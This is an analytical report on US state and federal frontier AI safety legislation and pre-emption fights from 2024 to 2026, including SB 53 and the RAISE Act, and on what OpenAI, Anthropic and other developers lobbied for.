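Most of Anthropic's requests would have weakened the July text of the bill, but both the version it proposed and the version it cautiously endorsed would have imposed more constraints than having no law. OpenAI's request would have eased constraints by either comparison, because without a comparable federal law the company would have been left with only its voluntary commitments.

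Anthropic accepted some duties that went beyond what it already did. It had already published a voluntary safety protocol, so a requirement to publish one added little. But its policy did not include liability for a catastrophe set off by a customer, with the protocol as evidence, or a legal bar on misleading statements. Amodei also called the amended bill, including its annual audits, a feasible burden, although he had not asked for the audits and worried about the rules for them. OpenAI supported none of these duties at state level and named no federal bill that contained them.

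Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted, but his reasons were largely different from OpenAI's. Frontier developers in California continued to write and enforce their own safety protocols.

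## The attempts to bar state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In their 2024 letters on SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that AI rules would ideally be federal, but Anthropic did not want the states to wait for Congress. That difference mattered in 2025, when House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and the largest technology companies reportedly lobbied for it. The Senate removed the ban, but the White House and members of Congress kept looking for other ways to override state law, and in October 2026 Anthropic made an attempt of its own.

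### OpenAI's request and Altman's testimony

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year and asked for relief from them. It argued that state laws would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors ignored the rules.

OpenAI proposed that developers could volunteer to work with a federal body, possibly a remodelled AI Safety Institute, on the national-security risks of their models. In return, they would get a single point of contact in government, an easier path to federal contracts and protection from liability, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. SB 1047 had been a rule of that kind. OpenAI was therefore asking to replace binding state duties with a partnership that companies could decline to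 join. Google's submission also asked for federal pre-emption of state laws affecting frontier models.

On 8 May Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Two years earlier he had asked senators to create a licensing agency, but he now said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He said he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules and wanted one light-touch federal framework. Asked about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI rules, he said he wasn't sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach.

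Altman gave his new view in public, so senators and voters heard the same position. The change probably came before his testimony, though. By August 2024, OpenAI was opposing California's bill while endorsing federal bills that required no testing, audits or safety protocols. The company's lobbying had therefore moved away from licensing at least nine months before Altman said so.

### The ten-year moratorium

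Within a week of the hearing, a House committee put a ten-year ban into the budget bill that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a collection of opponents' statements. The ban also covered automated decision systems, which include software much simpler than frontier models. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a safety law like SB 1047. Data & Society, a research institute, warned that the ban would also stop states from regulating landlords' use of algorithms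 to set rents.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. An outright ban on state laws would probably have been excluded. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. A state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the funds. Public Citizen called this "backdoor preemption" and said it made states choose between protecting residents and connecting them to the internet.

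A later draft attached the condition to a new $500 million fund, although opponents said the wording still threatened the larger sum. At the end of June Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic, to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses if they did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Sanders and Schneier, 2025, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

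The vote exaggerates how isolated the supporters were, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removal. The supporters' failure to find 50 votes is a more useful measure, since they had a Republican majority and needed only 50 votes and the Vice President's. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* made this point in October 2025 to argue that a later attempt, which would probably need 60 votes, had poor prospects.

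### Who lobbied for and against it

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies, openly supported it. The newspaper's sources on the four companies were unnamed, and there is no letter or draft amendment from any of them. Microsoft's public position was mixed, as its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said that month that banning state guardrails would hold the technology back.

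LD-2 reports that list the budget bill don't show whether a company lobbied on its provision barring state AI laws. The bill also covered taxes, health care and energy, so a technology company that listed it might have been lobbying for the bill's tax deductions for research.

Opponents of the ban included 17 Republican governors, the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Teamsters union and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which warned that the ban would override state laws against AI-generated child pornography. Anthropic was the exception among frontier developers. In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, published by Semafor on 30 May, Albergotti (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the company had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against the measure. Anthropic declined to comment.

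Six days later Amodei made the same case in the New York Times. He called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years, and wrote that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Anthropic's reported private requests thus matched its chief executive's public position.

Anthropic's opposition was probably not decisive, so its campaign is better evidence of its position than of its power. Republican governors and Blackburn had far more influence over the Republican votes that counted, and Albergotti thought at the time that the measure faced such high hurdles in Congress and the courts that Anthropic might not need to fight it.

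### What Anthropic objected to

Amodei was open to a federal standard that would pre-empt state AI laws. His article asked the White House and Congress to write a transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Developers of the most powerful models would have to disclose how they tested for dangerous abilities and what they did about the results. In the meantime, states could pass narrow disclosure rules, as long as these gave way to the federal standard (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

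In October, Amodei (2025) repeated the point in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" because it would have blocked the states without offering a federal alternative. He preferred one federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but said Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

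Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the rules should come from the federal government, but disagreed about what the states should get in return for giving up their power. Anthropic wanted Congress to impose a binding duty first, while OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership. Under the moratorium or OpenAI's proposal, a frontier developer might have faced no binding safety rule from either the states or the federal government.

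Still, the federal transparency standard that Anthropic sought in 2025 was modest. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy already led it to publish much of what Amodei wanted the law to require, so the standard would have added little to its work. If the standard had also overridden state laws, it might have spared Anthropic from outside audits required by a later state law. The 2025 campaign shows that Anthropic preferred some binding rule to none, but not how strong a rule it wanted.

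The patchwork argument greatly overstates the burden of state laws when it relies on the number of bills introduced, as OpenAI's did in March. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States enacted 131 of them, or about one in nine. Most of those laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The frontier safety laws at issue in Congress in 2026 came from California, New York and Illinois.

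Using its own assumptions, CCIA also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of the ban tried again in November 2025, when a House Republican leader suggested adding it to the annual defence bill. A draft executive order leaked at about the same time. The defence bill went ahead without the ban, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

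A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that week, so the order pressured states in other ways. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband money left over after building networks. The Senate had rejected a similar condition in July.

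The technology industry welcomed the order. OpenAI's vague lobbying report for that quarter leaves open whether the company had asked for it.

### Lawsuits and pressure on the states

xAI is the only frontier developer known to have challenged a state AI law in court. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law aimed mainly at discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement.

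Accounts differ on what followed. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, writes that the court blocked enforcement three days later, and counts the case as the task force's first win. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled. The court probably put the agreed pause into an order without deciding whether the law was valid. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

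A lawsuit is a direct request for relief, though LD-2 lobbying reports don't cover it. xAI's suit fits its earlier choices. Musk backed SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. In each case, the company or its owner accepted rules on catastrophic risk and resisted rules on other subjects.

The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it unfixable. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue them. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia,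 later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law.

### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What developers would face instead | Outcome by early December 2026 |
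|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that "impose undue burdens" | A light national standard, no new regulator | A recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Published safety plans and regular audits | Sponsors split it into 11 bills |
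| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, plus orders suspending a model | Testing, evaluation and reporting | Anthropic promised to revise it |

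The White House framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. It exempted several categories of state law (Consumer Finance Monitor, *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), including certain general laws and laws on the states' own purchasing and use of AI (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). Morgan Lewis considered the most concrete sign of legislation at that point to be a discussion draft by Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium.

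On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the first bill to offer states something substantial in return for preemption. States would lose the power to regulate how developers build models but could still regulate how people use them. Both the limit on state regulation and the federal transparency and audit duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

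Unions and campaigners who had fought the moratorium rejected this version too. The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, called any attempt to tie states' hands unacceptable, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state measures in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that three years was "a lifetime in AI".

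Anthropic responded on 10 June by publishing its own framework. It said Congress should not pre-empt state law without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The federal law had to be "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", and pre-emption had to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

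The framework (Anthropic (2026)) would limit pre-emption to functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and related reporting. It would have courts resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and complying with federal law would not make a developer immune from state lawsuits. These terms went well beyond Amodei's in 2025, when a transparency standard would have been enough.

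Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into 11 bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said the act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office also said the wider freeze would reach California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and parts of its SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content. Both deal more with product transparency than with catastrophes, so developers would have gained relief from state rules outside the area where Congress proposed new safety duties.

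These negotiations are hard to follow through LD-2 reports. Anthropic's report for the second quarter lists "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", a phrase broad enough to cover the Great American AI Act, which had no bill number yet. Anthropic filed the report three days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. This made public, for the first time, a pre-emption clause that Anthropic had written itself.

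The clause, which largely followed the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but kept state laws on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It also went further than the Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Only the federal Commerce Department could have sought a suspension order, and only under a demanding test. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, concluded that courts would find it harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law.

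Eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to stop it testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The suspension clause in Anthropic's draft might have prevented a court from granting such an order against any developer, including Anthropic.

AFP reported that the draft contradicted Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The draft was itself a proposed federal law, so it contradicted the statement only if the law was not strong, and by Anthropic's own test it probably wasn't. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework, and in places weaker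 than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's standard it should have contained no pre-emption. His comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The October draft's treatment of evaluators supports Bores's argument. In June, Anthropic had listed licensing evaluators among the functions that a federal law might take over from the states. The draft let evaluators certify themselves but would still have overridden state laws on outside evaluation.

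Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a milder critic, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He also suggested that a company concerned about safety might limit federal powers because a hostile president could abuse them. The US government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. The risk of abuse explains the high bar for federal action, but not why the bill would take the same power away from the states, which would have been a check on a federal government that was too lenient.

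Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also defended including pre-emption on the grounds that some members of Congress won't vote for AI legislation unless it constrains regulation somewhere. This is plausible, and it had been the logic of the Great American AI Act. But Cimino also said that Anthropic had since 2024 demanded a "very strong federal standard" in exchange for pre-emption, whereas Amodei's public terms in 2025 were much softer.

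### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

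On 30 November Amodei published proposals that also treated federal law as a minimum. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied with the federal rules would remain liable under existing tort law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This was a large concession for Anthropic, which could still face different rules in fifty states, a situation Amodei had called worse than a uniform rule a year earlier. The proposals were also well timed, coming eleven days after Trahan's summary and six weeks after the backlash to the leaked draft. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have recognised that a Democratic Congress was unlikely to pass anything else.

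CCIA still wants a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that the aim was not pre-emption "for its own sake" and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia and Butler, who spoke on the same panel, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

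### What opposition cost Anthropic

Albergotti's report of May 2025 describes the earliest known backlash against Anthropic's lobbying. Officials working on AI policy had come to see the company as an obstacle, and at a White House meeting they complained about its lobbying and its hiring of former Biden officials. They also objected that an Anthropic adviser had opposed a deal to send American AI technology to the Gulf states, and that Amodei had predicted AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

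The hostility became public in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Amodei replied with the statement that explained his objection to the moratorium. He spent most of it stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on, which suggests that Anthropic considered the quarrel damaging. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, and in June the company was forced to suspend its models.

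The moratorium does not explain all of this. The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models. In July 2025, the month of the Senate vote, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, so the lobbying had not shut it out of defence work. The safer conclusion is that Anthropic knowingly annoyed officials who could hurt it, while most of its rivals were seeking their favour. Companies don't usually do that for a position they hold only for show. Albergotti also saw a possible benefit, because AI researchers might regard Anthropic as more principled and be easier to recruit.

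### The five questions

OpenAI's public statements in 2025 matched its formal request. It asked for relief from state rules in a public document, and Altman defended the same aim before the Senate. That position contrasted with his 2023 testimony. Anthropic's public and private positions also matched during the moratorium fight, but they diverged in 2026, when it circulated a bill that fell short of its published conditions. It revised its position after the text leaked. The comparison is harder for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft because the claim that they lobbied for the moratorium rests on unnamed sources.

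The best evidence of what each developer asked for is OpenAI's submission and Anthropic's leaked draft, since both contain the companies' own words. OpenAI's request would have weakened the rules, whatever they were compared with, because it replaced enforceable state duties with voluntary ones. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium would have kept state laws in force, including any that bound Anthropic. Its October draft is harder to classify because it would have constrained developers in the many states without frontier laws, but replaced duties already enacted in California, New York and Illinois with a federal version that critics considered weaker. It would also have freed every developer from the risk that a state court might suspend a model.

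Neither company's 2025 position went much beyond what it already did voluntarily. OpenAI offered a partnership with no compulsory duties, and Amodei asked for disclosures that Anthropic already largely made. In June 2026 Anthropic first made its acceptance of pre-emption conditional on a demanding federal law, and it did not accept that states could go further until the end of November.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. But supporters of pre-emption had some success in two states. Colorado replaced its law under pressure from a lawsuit, and Utah's bill died after a White House letter. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois still stood, though New York's was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

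## Transparency laws in California and New York, 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a narrower frontier safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but neither lets the state block a release. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that had signed other safety agreements, and praised both laws after the governors signed them.

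### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety protocol, called a frontier AI framework. The protocol must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or evading control.

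When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts under those categories only if someone dies or is injured.

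The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. Anthropic had wanted to rule out such reports in 2024. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the report.

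Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Grounds include a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident and a company's failure to follow its own framework. The Attorney General can sue before anyone is harmed, but mainly to enforce promises the company wrote itself.

### What legislators cut

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle risk but sets no standard for those explanations, whereas SB 1047 would have held developers to a duty of reasonable care. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, calls this "a very light-touch approach". The bill had already lost several provisions by then.

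| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Training cost above $100m | Revenue above $100m | Revenue above $500m |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
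| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10m | $1m per violation |
| Who can change the scope | A state agency | The Attorney General | The legislature, on a department's advice |

According to the committee, legislators made the cuts "to address opposition concerns". They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which left outside auditors and testers unprotected, and excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

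Dropping the audit requirement was the biggest loss for safety. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that annual audits would check whether developers were following their own protocols, and that starting them in 2030 would give the new auditing industry time to grow. Without audits, the Attorney General depends on what companies disclose, what employees report and what outsiders notice.

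### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) argued that AI would not wait for Washington, a reason Amodei repeated in October. It also preferred SB 53's disclosure duties to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's SB 1047, a harsher judgment of that bill than Amodei's cautious approval in August 2024.

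Its main argument was that, as models became more powerful, competition between developers could put growing pressure on them to cut back their safety work and disclosures. A law would hold all of them to the practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed voluntarily.

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had asked for in July 2024, including published protocols, a rule against misleading the public about them, a 15-day deadline and no new regulator. It omitted the one request that would clearly have increased Anthropic's own exposure, making the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in its liability for a catastrophe. Existing negligence law still applies. Anthropic had based its 2024 argument against standards on the liability provision, but it did not ask for the provision again.

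Anthropic named three improvements for later. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The third resembles the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, which legislators had just deleted. Anthropic did not list audits. It is not publicly known whether the company had privately defended or opposed either provision before legislators cut them.

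### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI wrote to the governor on 11 August, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, did not mention the bill by name in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He recommended that California treat developers as compliant with its rules if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or enter a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

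Under OpenAI's proposed wording, a company would have satisfied California by signing either the EU Code or a federal agreement, whether or not it later kept its commitments, and the Attorney General would have had little left to enforce. The EU Code contains detailed safety duties, but the federal route was a voluntary agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test models for national-security risks. Such an agreement need not require a company to publish anything. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had announced that it would sign the Code, so a state law on these terms would have added nothing to its duties.

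Lehane repeated OpenAI's March argument to the Trump administration against state rules, and added that states could not run tests requiring classified information. The second point did not apply to SB 53, which did not require California to test models. Duplicate reporting is a real burden, but a narrower request would have dealt with it, such as letting one document meet both EU and California requirements while California kept its power to penalise false statements.

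Lehane's letter also asked the state to exempt small developers. The exemption would have favored challengers by leaving large companies with more duties, but his compliance proposal would have lifted those duties from any large company that signed.

The letter became public the next day with a post in which OpenAI (2025) repeated its call for national standards. The signed law contains a much smaller concession of the kind the letter sought. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company that then breaks the federal standard also violates California law. The EU Code and voluntary agreements don't qualify. The provision appears in the September text, a few weeks after Lehane's letter, but several trade groups were also pressing for changes then.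 After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53 is disputed. It registered no position with the Assembly committee, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Lehane's letter falls somewhere between these accounts, since he did not ask for a veto but did ask for an exemption that would have covered OpenAI.

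### Google, Meta and the trade groups

Google and Meta registered no position of their own either. Their trade association, CCIA, wrote jointly with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others opposed it outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes.

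The joint letter objected that SB 53 selected developers by size, although small companies such as China's DeepSeek could also build dangerous models. The governor's expert group had made the same point, as had Newsom in his veto message. Addressing the objection would have meant regulating start-ups, but the groups behind the letter proposed no wording to do so. Their specific requests would all have reduced developers' duties. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexibility on the 15-day deadline, fewer reports on internal risks and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

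Google and Meta were members of these associations, though a member can disagree with its association. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. That is somewhat at odds with CCIA's letter, though the letter had also praised the recent amendments.

### The subpoenas

Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI used that lawsuit to demand documents from several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53. On 10 October 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said he had kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from the bill.

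Calvin said OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, and another to him personally. The demands also covered private communications with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and material about SB 53. He said Musk neither funded Encode nor was involved with the bill. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Encode objected to handing over the communications, and he said OpenAI never replied.

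Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called The Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee his organisation had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had registered its support for SB 53, but Johnston's complaint was about the restructuring. At least seven nonprofits received demands, according to press reports.

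Kwon answered that the subpoenas arose from the Musk case. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that took Musk's side. Kwon added that deputies often serve legal papers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not look good.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money and Musk, since a party that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect the other side to ask who is behind it. It accounts less well for the demand for Encode's communications about a transparency bill. OpenAI might have suspected that Musk was also using legislation against it, because he had publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024. But it could have tested that suspicion by asking only for communications with Musk or his representatives. The broader demand would have shown OpenAI how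 a sponsor of a pending bill was dealing with legislators. OpenAI's motive remains unproven, and the bill became law.

None of this appears in lobbying disclosures, which leave out court proceedings.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. The June text required developers to put a written safety protocol in place before deploying a frontier model, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Developers also had to review the protocol every year and could not release an unsafe model.

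New York legislators dropped the audit requirement from the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* before passing it in June 2025, so Governor Hochul's later rewrite did not remove it. The redaction rules in the State Senate's text of the bill as introduced cover a "safety and security protocol or audit report", but the corresponding definition in the text that passed mentions only the protocol. The two drafts don't show who asked for the change.

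New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul then opened negotiations over such changes with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and at first treated it as her best offer. The sponsors later won back some provisions.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's opening proposal | Final law |
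|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | By computing cost | By revenue, as in California | By revenue, above $500m |
| Unsafe models | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including imminent threats | 15 days, only for definite incidents | 72 hours, including incidents the developer reasonably believes occurred |
| Safety plan | In place before release | How the developer "approaches" risks | How it "handles" them, in detail |
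| Highest penalty | $10m, then $30m | Probably $1m, as in California | $1m, then $3m |
| New state office | No | No | Yes, with power to make rules |

The penalty figures come from Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a single cap of $1 million per violation, but BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill also lists $3 million for later violations.

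Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending act repeals the June article. Its statement of purpose follows California's almost word for word, including the hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, and large developers must file disclosure statements with it and pay towards its costs.

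The governor asked for the cuts, and the sponsors asked for the restorations. It is less certain who persuaded the governor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memorandum, in which she said the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and Gounardes accused technology and venture-capital interests of trying to write the law themselves. No letter or draft ties a particular cut to OpenAI or Anthropic.

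Measuring size by revenue instead of computing cost spares developers that have raised billions of dollars but sell little, as well as some Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million a year, so both versions covered them and this change did not benefit them. The lower penalties and the removal of the release ban benefited both companies directly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about RAISE

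Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the company had taken no official position on the bill, but that it seemed too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had written the bill to exclude those companies. OpenAI seems to have taken no public position on the June text.

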